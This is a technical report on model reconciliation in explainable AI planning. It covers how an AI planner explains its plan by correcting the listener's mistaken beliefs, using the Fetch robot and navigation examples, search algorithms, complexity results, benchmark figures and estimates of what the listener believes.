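# AI explanations that correct the user's beliefs: how model reconciliation works, misleads and is tested

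## Two ways to explain a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. A system can explain a decision by giving its reasons, or by finding and correcting what the person asking has got wrong. Researchers in automated planning have developed the second approach in some detail since 2017, under the name model reconciliation, but the idea is much older and draws on linguistics, philosophy and psychology.

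A navigation app sends a driver home by the ring road, although the way over the bridge is shorter, and the driver asks why. The app could explain that it compared eleven routes on current traffic and that the ring road had the lowest expected travel time, 34 minutes. This is true, but the driver would still be puzzled, because he expects the bridge route to take twenty. The app could instead say that the bridge closed to cars this morning. That would resolve his confusion, even though it doesn't mention the ring road.

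In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of work in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and this report does the same. The listener is the person who receives the explanation. The listener's mental model is what they believe about the AI's task, abilities and goals, which for the driver includes a map on which the bridge is open. The foil is the alternative that the listener expected or would have preferred, here the route over the bridge. People often leave the foil unspoken, so an answer can address the wrong one. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that he did it because that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than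 something else, but not why he robbed at all.

The AI's model, the listener's beliefs about that model, and the AI's estimate of those beliefs are easy to confuse. The app's map shows the bridge as closed, but the driver thinks the app's map shows it as open. To identify the bridge as the thing to mention, the app needs an estimate of what the driver thinks. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give each of the three its own symbol and add a separate model of what the human wants and can do, which a robot needs in order to help someone. When an algorithm "updates the mental model", it edits the estimate, since that is the only version inside the machine, and the driver's actual beliefs may not change to match. If the estimate wrongly includes the driver having heard about the closure, the app will leave out the one fact that would have helped.

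### What a planner works with

Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. A planning problem consists of an initial state (the facts that hold at the start), a goal (the facts that should hold at the end) and a set of available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when the agent performs it. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a sequence that doesn't reach the goal is assigned infinite cost. An optimal plan is one with the lowest possible cost.

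*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses an example in which Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, has to carry a block from one place to another. Fetch may topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. So in its own model, the action "move" has two preconditions, a tucked hand and a lowered torso, and "tuck" achieves both. The robot's optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. A person who has never thought about the robot's balance has a model without these preconditions, and so expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put it down.

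Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the best plan in that model. Let R be the robot's model and H the listener's, and let every action cost one unit. The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model, where C(π, R) = C\*(R) = 4. It also costs 4 in the listener's model, but C\*(H) = 3, so the robot seems to be wasting a step. Once the listener accepts a single correction, that moving requires a tucked hand, the three-step plan no longer works. C\*(H) rises to 4, and the robot's plan is optimal in the listener's model too.

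### The objection to soliloquy

In most earlier work on explaining plans, the planner used its own model to show that its plan was correct and to justify its choices. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a soliloquy, and their examples include a 1990 paper by one of them, Kambhampati. They objected that such an explanation helps only a listener who already shares the planner's model, and that in most interactions between people and machines, the person does not.

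A soliloquy can correct a false belief by accident, so the objection needs some qualification. A traditional way to explain why an action is in a plan is to trace a chain of causes from the action to the goal. For example, Fetch tucks its arm because moving requires a tucked hand, and it moves because the block has to be elsewhere. A listener who hears this learns the missing precondition. But the driver's false belief is about a bridge that the chosen route does not use, so even a thorough account of the route may not mention it. In general, a decision can look wrong because of a false belief about an option that the system rejected, and explaining the option it chose is then an unreliable way to correct that belief.

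For some listeners, the system's own reasons are the right explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues make an exception for the expert "debugger" who knows the system's internals, and Sreedharan and colleagues add that people in this role have a stake in understanding the machine on its own terms and will accept explanations that nobody else could follow. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts explanations by audience along these lines. Someone improving a search algorithm wants to see the search, perhaps as an interactive picture of the search tree. The survey recommends model reconciliation only for end users and marks it as not applicable for the person who wrote the planner's model.

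An end user may also have every fact right but be unable to do the computation. A driver who knows about the bridge but cannot compare eleven routes in their head has no false belief to correct, and wants to see the comparison. The 2020 survey calls this kind of help inference reconciliation. Krarup and colleagues also trace questions about plans to two sources, a difference between the models and a limit on someone's reasoning. The Fetch example leaves out the second source, because its listener is assumed to plan as well as the robot once the facts are right.

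Writers on explanation often call the first approach justification, but the word can mislead. Miller uses it for an account of why a decision is good, whether or not the account describes how the system reached it. By that definition the remark about the bridge is also a justification, since it doesn't describe how the app searched for a route. Both approaches can show that a decision is good, but they differ in whose beliefs the answer starts from.

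### Correcting users in the 1980s

Programs that correct their users predate the work on robot plans by about three decades. Researchers who built question-answering interfaces to databases and expert systems (programs that give advice in a specialist field) noticed that a true answer can leave someone worse informed. *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) strengthens the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that one should not say what one believes to be false. Under the stronger rule, a speaker who expects a true statement to suggest something false should add whatever blocks the suggestion. Suppose a user asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but unlike most associate professors, he does not have tenure. A bare "yes" would lead the user to assume that he does, so the system should also say that he lacks it. Similarly, if a student asks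 too late in the term whether it is still possible to drop a course, a plain "no" from an expert suggests that nothing can be done, when the student could take an incomplete and ask for more time.

No system can check every conclusion that a user might draw. Joshi and colleagues therefore limited the system's duty to false conclusions that it can check against the knowledge it already had to consult for the direct answer. This makes the problem tractable, but they acknowledged that the system will miss any false conclusion that only the rest of its knowledge could expose.

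In these cases the user has not yet made a mistake. McCoy's *Correcting Object-Related Misconceptions*, published the same year, deals with mistakes the user has already revealed, such as the belief that a whale is a fish. In transcripts, human experts seldom only told the user that the belief was wrong. They also gave the right answer, and often refuted the reasoning they suspected was behind the mistake. For example, an expert might agree that a whale has fins and lives in the water, but explain that it breathes through lungs and feeds its young with milk.

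McCoy built this habit into a program, which she described in *The ROMPER System* (1986). ROMPER keeps a user model, defined as what the system believes the user believes, and searches it for a likely source of the error. If the user model represents whales as similar to fish in general, the program concedes that whales have fins and live in water, then gives the facts that outweigh those similarities. If it represents whales as similar to sharks, the program concedes that likeness instead. If the program finds neither pattern, it only states the correction. The transcripts are evidence that experts correct people this way, which is weaker than evidence that the method works. McCoy defined a misconception as any discrepancy between the user's beliefs and the system's, and assumed that the system was the expert, so a program built this way will correct a user who is right whenever its own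 knowledge is wrong.

The closest forerunner in planning terms is Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986). Earlier programs that inferred a user's plan from a question assumed that the user and the system held the same beliefs about what actions do. Pollack dropped this assumption and treated a plan as a state of mind, made up of intentions and beliefs about which acts are possible and what they bring about. Suppose a user wants to keep Tom from reading a mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. If there is no such setting, the system should say so and suggest a protected directory. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager, to whom file permissions do not apply, the system should give the command and warn that it will not keep Tom out. The system can choose between these replies only because it represents the user's beliefs separately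 from its own and checks them one at a time.

All of this depends on a decent user model, which *The Correction Machine* (1989) tried to do without. Its advisor program explains why it does not share a user's mistaken belief, without trying to work out why the user holds it. The program can do this even when it has little information about the user. This is a sensible fallback, but unlike McCoy's approach, it can't address the reasoning behind the error.

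Pollack's program checks the user's plan for false beliefs. In the 2017 work, the plan is the machine's, and the user's false beliefs make it look like a bad plan.

### Explanation relative to what someone already believes

Philosophers reached a related position by asking what an explanation is. Peter Gärdenfors argued in the 1980s that one can judge an explanation only relative to an epistemic state, meaning what a person knows and how likely they consider everything else to be. On his account, a fact needs explaining when it is surprising, and an explanation supplies information that would have made it less surprising. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adapts one of his examples. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she has just been in Rome. This is a good answer if Bob can infer that she was in the sun there, but a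 poor one if he knows that it rained in Rome all week.

Reducing surprise cannot be the whole story. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone ignorant enough of biology might find the outcome less surprising on hearing about the pills, but the pills do not explain it. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore kept the dependence on what a person knows and added causation. Let K be the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A statement X explains a fact F, for that listener, if

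- F holds in every situation in K;
- in every situation in K where X is true, X is an actual cause of F (roughly, F would not have happened without X, possibly with some other factors held fixed);
- no part of X would do the same job alone;
- X is false somewhere in K, so that the listener does not know it already.

Because of the last condition, the right explanation varies from person to person. Suppose Mr Johansson has lung cancer and worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not that asbestos is dangerous needs to learn that it can cause lung cancer. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about Mr Johansson needs to hear where he worked.

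Harding and colleagues keep only the first condition. They argue that the other features written into earlier definitions emerge from conversation once the model includes a speaker who chooses words with the listener in mind. When their simplest listener hears "because X", it rules out every situation in which X is not a cause of the fact and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

This works well for a listener who is uncertain, but it has no obvious way to handle one who is certain and mistaken, because rescaling a probability of zero still gives zero. The driver who is sure that the bridge is open gives zero probability to every situation in which it is closed, so there is no such situation left to keep. Model reconciliation starts from the mistaken listener, and its corrections must be able to remove facts from a mental model as well as add them.

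### How people explain to each other

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications to see how people explain things. Researchers in planning now routinely cite three of his findings, that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. They don't expect a complete list of causes, and the explainer picks out one or two. Explainers also fit the explanation to what they think the other person believes.

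An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller describes, supports the last finding. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner, actually a researcher, who they believed knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They favoured causes that they thought the partner had not heard of. This is good evidence that people adapt their explanations to what a listener does not know, but the experiment did not test whether they adapt to what a listener wrongly believes, which matters most here. Miller also points out that an explainer may care more about winning trust than about conveying the true cause, and an explanation chosen to win trust is closer to persuasion.

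The contrast lets a machine give a shorter answer. To explain why it labelled an image as a beetle and not a spider, a program only needs to mention the six legs, whereas a full account would also have to cover the eyes and wings. The contrast also helps to locate the error, because a person who names a foil points to the part of the model they do not understand. When a driver asks "why not the bridge?", the app can look for the error in what the driver believes about the bridge.

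It is less certain how often people name a foil so clearly. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. They classed 151 questions, about 90 percent, as contrastive questions about a particular choice in the plan. But the largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. The foil there is any plan without that action, which gives the system much less information than "why not the bridge?" does. Only 35 questions asked why the plan used one action at a given point instead of another. The exact proportions are unreliable with only 15 participants, but a system that relies on its listener to name a precise alternative will often have to work out what the listener had in mind.

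## Computing the smallest correction that explains a plan

If a listener hasn't said which alternative they had in mind, an AI planner can justify its plan against all of them at once. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues did this by looking for a correction to the listener's beliefs after which the listener can find no plan better than the AI's.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, set out the problem in full. It has three inputs: the AI's model R, the listener's mental model H, and a plan π that is optimal in R, so that C(π, R) = C\*(R). The plan needs explaining when it is not optimal in H. Either the listener can see a cheaper plan, or the listener thinks that π would not work at all, in which case its cost in H is infinite. An explanation is a model update E, which turns H into a new mental model H + E, such that

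C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E).

The equation allows ties. Afterwards the listener may still see other plans that are just as good as π, but none that are better.

If the listener does name a foil, the condition is usually easier to meet. π only has to reach the goal in H + E and cost less there than the foil. Suppose the driver from the navigation example also believes, wrongly, that a tunnel is open and faster than the ring road. The app can answer "why not the bridge?" by saying only that the bridge is closed. An explanation that satisfies the equation also has to correct the belief about the tunnel.

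The equation is also needed when the listener is too pessimistic and expects the AI to need a plan with a higher cost than π. Showing that π works may not be enough, because the listener's other mistakes can make a third plan appear to have a lower cost than π.

For simplicity, all of this assumes that the AI knows H exactly and that the listener plans as well as the AI does. The next section drops the first assumption. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the second by accepting an update once the cost of π is within a small margin of the best plan's cost.

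### A model as a set of facts

To search for an update, a program needs a way to list the possible updates. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore write a whole planning model as a set of small facts, of six kinds:

- a condition holds in the initial state;
- a condition is part of the goal;
- an action has a certain precondition;
- an action makes a certain condition true;
- an action makes a certain condition false;
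- an action has a certain cost.

Two models of the same task are then two sets, and they differ in the facts that only one of them contains. An edit either adds one fact that R contains or removes one that R doesn't, so each edit removes exactly one difference and creates none. An explanation is a sequence of edits from H towards R, but their order doesn't matter, so we can treat it as a set. If the two models differ in n facts, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of edits, including the empty one.

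The restriction on edits limits the AI to corrections that its own model supports. These corrections can still be false, since the AI's model may be wrong. Without the restriction, the same search could also produce explanations that the AI's model contradicts. A later section on persuasion covers these.

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that scouts a damaged building while a commander follows its progress from outside. Both start with the building's blueprint, but the disaster has closed some passages and opened others, and only the robot has seen the changes. The commander expects the robot to take a route that rubble has closed. The robot instead takes one that the commander believes is blocked. To explain its plan, the robot needs to correct only one belief, by telling the commander that its route is clear. The commander then sees that this route is the best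 one available, so the robot need not mention the rubble on the other.

### What an explanation should satisfy

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed four requirements for an explanation. It is complete if it satisfies the equation above, and concise if it contains few edits. It is monotonic if it stays complete whatever further true differences the listener learns about, meaning that π is optimal in every model that results from making the corrections in E and any selection of the remaining ones. It is computable if the AI can find it without too much work.

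Sreedharan and colleagues call the number of edits a first approximation of how hard an explanation is to understand. Some corrections are much harder to understand than others. The search can account for this by giving each edit its own weight, but the published experiments weight all edits equally.

Monotonicity matters when the listener has other sources of information. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a doctor who tells a patient less than they would tell a colleague, but has to avoid saying anything that later details would seem to contradict.

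The simplest candidate is the plan patch, which reveals every difference that concerns an action in the plan. It is easy to compute, but it can be incomplete, because the listener's mistake may concern an action that the plan does not use. A plan patch for the ring road would leave out the bridge. The full model patch reveals every difference between the two models, so it is always complete and monotonic. Computing it only requires comparing two sets, but it may be very long. The minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest edits, and the minimally monotonic explanation is the monotonic one with the fewest edits. Sreedharan and colleagues compare these explanations, along with an approximation to the minimally complete explanation, as follows.

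| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | no | yes | no | yes |
| Full model patch | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Minimally complete | yes | yes | no | uncertain |
| Minimally monotonic | yes | yes | yes | uncertain |
| Approximate minimally complete | no | yes | no | yes |

A "no" here means that the property is not guaranteed, so a plan patch may still be complete. Plan patches are less concise than the "yes" for conciseness implies, as the benchmarks below show.

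### The Fetch robot in full

The Fetch example from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. The robot's plan has four steps, and the listener expects the same plan without the tuck. Both models also contain a separate action, crouch, which lowers the torso and does nothing else. The listener's model differs from the robot's in three facts:

- *hand*: moving requires a tucked hand;
- *torso*: moving requires a lowered torso;
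- *tuck*: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The listener knows none of these. Three differences give eight possible mental models, one for each set of corrections the listener might have accepted.

| Corrections accepted | Steps in the listener's best plan | The robot's plan, as the listener sees it | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | works, 4 steps | no |
| *hand* | 4 | works, 4 steps | yes |
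| *torso* | 4 | fails | no |
| *tuck* | 3 | works, 4 steps | no |
| *hand*, *torso* | 5 | fails | no |
| *hand*, *tuck* | 4 | works, 4 steps | yes |
| *torso*, *tuck* | 4 | works, 4 steps | yes |
| all three | 4 | works, 4 steps | yes |

The only complete explanation with a single edit is *hand*, the correction used in the previous section, so it is the minimally complete one.

Suppose the listener later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso. This is true, but it overturns the explanation, because the listener still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso. They now think the robot must both tuck and crouch before it moves. The best plan in their model has five steps, and the robot's plan seems to leave one out, so they think the plan they had accepted cannot work.

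Chakraborti and colleagues' monotonic explanation consists of *torso* and *tuck*. The robot says that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The only remaining difference is *hand*, and the last row of the table shows that learning it changes nothing. No single edit gives an explanation that stays valid whatever else the user learns, so two edits are the minimum.

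This explanation omits the fact that the robot must tuck its hand. The listener still thinks that the robot could crouch instead and drive off with its arm out, which would also take four steps. If they ask "why not just crouch?", the explanation gives them no reason to prefer tucking. Monotonicity ensures that further corrections won't change the listener's verdict on the plan, but it doesn't remove every false belief, as the section on misleading explanations discusses.

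The table contains another monotonic explanation of the same length, *hand* and *tuck*. Minimal explanations are not unique in general, and the definitions give no reason to choose one over another, but here the choice determines what the listener still gets wrong. A listener given *hand* and *tuck* knows that the arm must be tucked but not that the torso must be down. This gap is less likely to cause trouble, because tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally complete explanation *hand* is part of this pair but not of the published one, so a minimally complete explanation is not always part of a given minimally monotonic one. It is never longer than a minimally monotonic one, though, because every monotonic explanation is also complete.

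### Searching from the listener's side and from the AI's

To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues start from the mental model and search outwards, trying smaller updates before larger ones:

1. Put H in a queue, with an empty set of edits.
2. Take out a model with the fewest edits, and compute an optimal plan in it.
3. If that plan costs the same as π does in this model, stop and return the edits.
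4. Otherwise, add to the queue every new model that is one further edit closer to R, and go back to step 2.

The search must end because it would eventually reach R, where π is optimal. It tries all updates of one size before any larger ones, so the first success has the fewest edits possible. In the Fetch example, it first tests the uncorrected model, which fails, and then tests single edits until it reaches *hand*.

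When several updates have the same size, the search first tries edits to actions in π or in the plan that currently looks best to the listener. As long as another plan looks better than π, at least one of the missing edits must make π look better or that other plan look worse, so the search leaves edits that affect neither plan until later.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from R, where the listener has no false beliefs about the task, and puts the listener's mistakes back one at a time. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that the AI can safely leave uncorrected, and the explanation corrects all the others. If a set of mistakes makes π look suboptimal or unworkable, no larger set containing it is safe, because the listener could later learn about the other mistakes and be left with only the bad set. The search therefore records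 each bad set and skips every larger set that contains it.

In the Fetch example, the search first restores the listener's ignorance of *hand*, and π remains optimal. The same is true of *torso*. Restoring the ignorance of *tuck* makes the robot's plan fail, so the search rules out every set that contains it. That leaves only *hand* and *torso* together to test. With the ignorance of both restored, the listener's best plan has three steps again. The AI can therefore leave either mistake uncorrected, but not both, which gives the two monotonic explanations above. The single edit *hand* is complete, but the search never tests it because it would leave the listener ignorant of *tuck*.

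### Why the optimality test is the bottleneck

Both searches require checking whether π is optimal in each model they visit. Simulating π step by step easily shows whether it works, and finding one better plan is enough to show that it isn't optimal. But proving that π is optimal requires ruling out every better plan, so each step of the search contains its own planning problem.

The number of models adds to the computing time. Ten differences produce 1,024 models. If the smallest complete explanation has two edits, the forward search tests at most 56 of them: the uncorrected model, ten with one edit and 45 with two. If the explanation has five edits, the search tests at most 638.

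Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, analysed the problem's worst-case difficulty when plans are compared by their number of actions. Deciding whether any explanation exists is trivial, because the full model patch always is one. Deciding whether there is an explanation with exactly k edits is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here X is an update and Y ranges over the plans shorter than π. The better-known class NP covers questions that ask only whether there is an X that meets an easily checked condition, such as a route shorter than 100 kilometres.

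The proof traces the difficulty to two tasks, choosing the edits and testing whether the plan is optimal. It turns any logical formula of the form "for some X, for every Y" into an explanation problem in which the choice of edits fixes the values of X and the optimality test covers every Y. The plan to be explained is long and always reaches the goal. A shorter plan can reach it only with values of Y that make the formula false, so the long plan is optimal exactly when the formula holds for every Y.

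Chakraborti and colleagues had already proposed a way to avoid the test. Their approximation runs the forward search but accepts an update as soon as three conditions hold:

- π reaches the goal in the updated model;
- π has become cheaper than it was in H, or the plan that the listener originally expected no longer works;
- every action in π produces something that a later action or the goal needs.

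The program can check these three conditions without finding a new optimal plan. The last one must hold for any optimal plan, since dropping an unneeded action would improve the plan. But all three can also hold when π is not optimal, so the explanation may be incomplete. For the driver with two false beliefs, all three hold once the app has said that the bridge is closed. The ring road works, the expected route does not, and every stretch of the ring road is needed to get home. The approximate search would stop there, and the driver would still ask about the tunnel.

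### How much minimal explanations save

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (directing vehicles that collect data on another planet) and Logistics (delivering packages by truck and aeroplane). They created each mental model by deleting preconditions and effects at random from the AI's model. The table gives the range over the four problems in each domain. The times are for the forward search that tries relevant edits first.

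| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total differences | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Edits in the plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Edits in the minimally complete explanation | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Edits in the minimally monotonic explanation | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find the minimally complete explanation | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |
| Seconds to find the minimally monotonic explanation | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |

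In Rover, the AI can explain its plan with one or two of ten possible corrections. The plan patch, which is meant to be concise, covers nine or all ten and still isn't guaranteed to be complete. Monotonic explanations are no longer than minimally complete ones here, so the listener gets the extra protection without having more to take in, but they take the AI at least nineteen times as long to compute.

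Logistics is the exception because nearly every difference between the models matters to the plan. Minimal explanations there save at most one edit out of five, and in two of the four problems the smallest complete explanation is the full model patch. Revealing everything in such a domain would be much faster than spending more than a minute looking for a shorter explanation. The backward search for monotonic explanations is quick there because putting back almost any single mistake spoils the plan, so the search runs out of safe sets almost immediately.

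In BlocksWorld and Rover, the approximation found explanations of the same size as the exact search, in almost the same time. It saved a lot of time only in two Logistics problems, where it took 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100. But in both it returned three edits, when the smallest complete explanation has five, so its explanations must have been incomplete. Trying relevant edits first helped more in BlocksWorld, where it cut the time for one problem from 35 seconds to 12, but it made little difference in the other two domains.

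In a separate BlocksWorld test, the exact forward search slowed sharply as the number of differences rose from three to ten. Its time went from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one problem and from 18.2 to 6,849.9 seconds, or almost two hours, on another. With seven differences, the second problem took only ten minutes. Helped by its list of bad sets, the backward search had to expand only 32 to 128 of the 1,024 possible models on four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences.

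These figures come from artificial listeners. Real people's mistakes are not random deletions and may well be concentrated in the parts of a task that are hardest to see, as with Fetch's balance. The mental models in these tests also contain no invented preconditions or effects, so the searches only had to add facts. For other kinds of mistake, the savings should still depend on how many of the differences are relevant to the plan, but the percentages might change.

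### Faster methods

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, replaced the search through models with programs that solve logical formulas. They translate the planning problem into statements about which facts hold, and which actions happen, at each time step. If plans are compared only by their number of steps, a working plan of n steps is optimal when the goal is false at every step before the last. The plan's optimality follows from the AI's statements but not from the listener's, so the task is to find the smallest set of the AI's statements that would make it follow for the listener too.

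Their method learns from each failed attempt. They illustrate it with abstract formulas that have the same structure as this example. An AI's knowledge base contains five facts about a parcel. The parcel went by road or by air. Air parcels carry a customs label, and this one has none. Air parcels also appear in the airport's log, and this one does not. The listener knows only that the parcel has no label, and the AI's task is to show that it went by road.

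The method starts with an empty explanation, which fails. This failure shows that any successful explanation must include at least one of the two general rules about air parcels, so the method tries the rule about labels. That fails too, because the listener does not know that road and air were the only options, so the explanation must also include this fact. Each failure has produced a list of statements, at least one of which the explanation must include. A set that contains at least one member of every list is called a hitting set, hence the paper's title. The method now picks the smallest such set, which is the rule about labels and the fact about road and air. This explanation works, and no smaller one could have.

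When the listener's model lacked only one precondition or one effect per action, this method and the 2017 search took similar amounts of time on most problems. With more missing, this method was usually much faster, by up to about 100 times in the authors' estimate. When every action lacked several preconditions and effects, the 2017 search failed to finish any of the twelve problems within 25 minutes, while this method took between 0.2 and 137 seconds. But on one BlocksWorld problem with a moderate number of differences, this method took 125 seconds and the 2017 search took 9.5.

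The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods solve slightly different problems. In their complexity paper, Sreedharan and colleagues object that the logical definition adds statements to the listener's beliefs but does not remove any. The algorithm does remove some beliefs when they contradict the AI's, which would cover the driver's belief that the bridge is open. But a listener may also wrongly believe that an action has a certain effect. If the AI's plan never uses that action, the two sets of statements may be consistent, and the listener will keep believing in a shortcut that does not exist. Vasileiou and colleagues built their test listeners by removing parts of the AI's model, so their experiments could not reveal this problem. Their speed gains are good evidence about listeners who lack information, but weaker evidence about listeners with false beliefs.

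Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) write in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most systems still use blind search, almost a decade after the first paper. They propose to solve the problem with an existing planner by rewriting it as a contest between two agents, known as Stackelberg planning. The leader chooses up to k edits to the mental model and then carries out π. The follower wins if π has failed, or if it can reach the goal in fewer steps. Any edits the follower cannot beat are a complete explanation. They also tried a version without a follower, in which actions with several possible outcomes represent all the shorter plans.

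They tested both versions on 100 problems from four domains, five for each of 20 original planning tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The Stackelberg version and blind search solved all 100, the hitting-set method solved 70, and the version with uncertain outcomes solved 18. Surprisingly, blind search was faster on average than the Stackelberg version for ten of the 20 tasks. On the largest tasks in Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, blind search took about 50 seconds on average and the Stackelberg version took 328.

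Sreedharan and Bercher attribute this to the shortness of the explanations, most of which needed only one to three edits. The models also differed in just five facts, so blind search had at most 32 models to consider. In BlocksWorld, where the explanations were longest, the Stackelberg version was faster on every task. The experiment does not show how well any of the methods would work with ten differences, the number that slowed the original search to two hours. A better method would be most useful on problems of that size.

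### When optimality cannot be decided

All these methods assume that a program can work out whether a plan is optimal, given enough time. This assumption fails for many hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with continuous change, as when a robot moves between rooms while its battery drains. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists, so none can always decide whether a better one does.

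*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) changes the problem by limiting the number of steps in a plan and explaining why no plan exists within that limit, rather than why a given plan is the best. The user expects the task to be possible, and the AI has to correct the beliefs that make it seem so.

His main example is a warehouse divided into cells, where a robot starts with 10 units of charge and has to deliver a box. It uses charge at a rate of 2 units in an ordinary cell and 4 in a cell where the floor is slippery with oil. The listener doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles, and expects the robot to stop at a charging station on the way.

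The program checks each route that the listener might expect. It first ignores the battery and tests whether the AI's map allows every move. If not, the explanation is the first impossible move, for example into a cell with an obstacle. If the route is clear, the program takes the battery into account and tests whether the route would work according to the listener's beliefs. If it would not, there is nothing to correct. The remaining routes seem feasible to the listener but are not, and for these the program looks for a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. On one route, this set identifies two oily cells just before the charging station, where the robot runs out of charge.

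The program can explain in a fraction of a second why a single route fails, but the number of routes grows very quickly with the step limit. In one warehouse problem, a limit of seven steps left three routes, and the program took about one second. With a limit of 15 steps, there were 98,862 routes, and it took more than three and a half hours. The program gives one or more reasons for each group of routes, but Sarwar does not try to find the smallest set of corrections that would cover them all. The program also does not yet update the listener's model of the battery. It reports the stretch of floor where the charge runs out, and the listener has to infer that the robot uses more power there than they thought.

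## Estimating what the listener believes

The searches in the previous section test every explanation against the AI's estimate of the listener's beliefs. If the estimate is wrong, an explanation can pass the test and still fail with the actual listener.

Suppose the Fetch robot wrongly estimates that its listener knows tucking the arm lowers the torso. By that estimate, the listener is missing only the two preconditions for moving, a tucked hand and a lowered torso. Mentioning either one would complete the explanation, and nothing in the search favors one over the other. If the robot mentions the torso, the listener concludes that the robot must crouch before moving, which its plan doesn't include. The listener, who had thought only that the plan wasted a step, now thinks it cannot work, even though the robot has said nothing false. If the robot mentions the hand instead, the wrong estimate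 does no harm.

The AI can also underestimate what the listener knows and repeat things they already know. This is usually a milder fault, though Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) expect it to annoy people and perhaps reduce their trust. The AI can still say too little even if it reveals every difference between the two models, because it finds those differences by comparing its own model with the estimate. Only describing its entire model would avoid this risk, but few listeners would sit through such a long explanation.

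In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues gradually relax the assumption that the robot knows the listener's mental model. In the mildest case, the robot is unsure about only a few facts.

### A few uncertain facts

An annotated model separates the facts that are definitely in the listener's mental model from those that may or may not be, and gives each uncertain fact a probability. Such a model can come from a program that learns what people believe by watching them plan, when the observations don't settle every fact. With k uncertain facts there are 2ᵏ possible mental models. The probability of a particular model m is

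L(m) is the product of p(f) for every uncertain fact f that m contains and 1 − p(f) for every uncertain fact f that m lacks.

The robustness of an explanation E is the total probability of the models in which it works:

R(E) = the sum of L(m) over all m in which C(π, m + E) = C\*(m + E).

In the example where the app chose the ring road, the bridge and the tunnel are both closed, and either would be faster if it were open. The app assigns a probability of 0.8 to the driver thinking the bridge is open, and 0.3 to him thinking the tunnel is. He could hold any of four combinations of beliefs, and the table shows which explanations would satisfy him in each case.

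| The driver thinks these are open | Probability | No explanation | "The bridge is closed" | "The tunnel is closed" | Both statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge and tunnel | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | no | no | no | yes |
| bridge only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | no | yes | no | yes |
| tunnel only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | no | no | yes | yes |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Robustness** | | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

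Mentioning only the bridge works for 70 percent of drivers if the app's probabilities are accurate. If the chance that a driver thinks the tunnel is open is really 0.6, the same explanation works for 40 percent. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the two beliefs as independent, but a driver who missed the news about one closure has probably missed the other.

Giving both statements has a robustness of 1 whatever the probabilities are, but it can still fail if the driver has a false belief missing from the app's list, for example that a ferry is running.

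### One explanation for everyone, or questions first

Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation with a robustness of 1 a conformant explanation. In one of their rescue examples, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, which gives 16 possible mental models. The conformant explanation has three corrections: the robot cannot use its hands, clearing rubble requires hands, and a certain passage is not clear. The commander already knows that clearing rubble requires hands, but the robot has no way to tell that the commander knows this.

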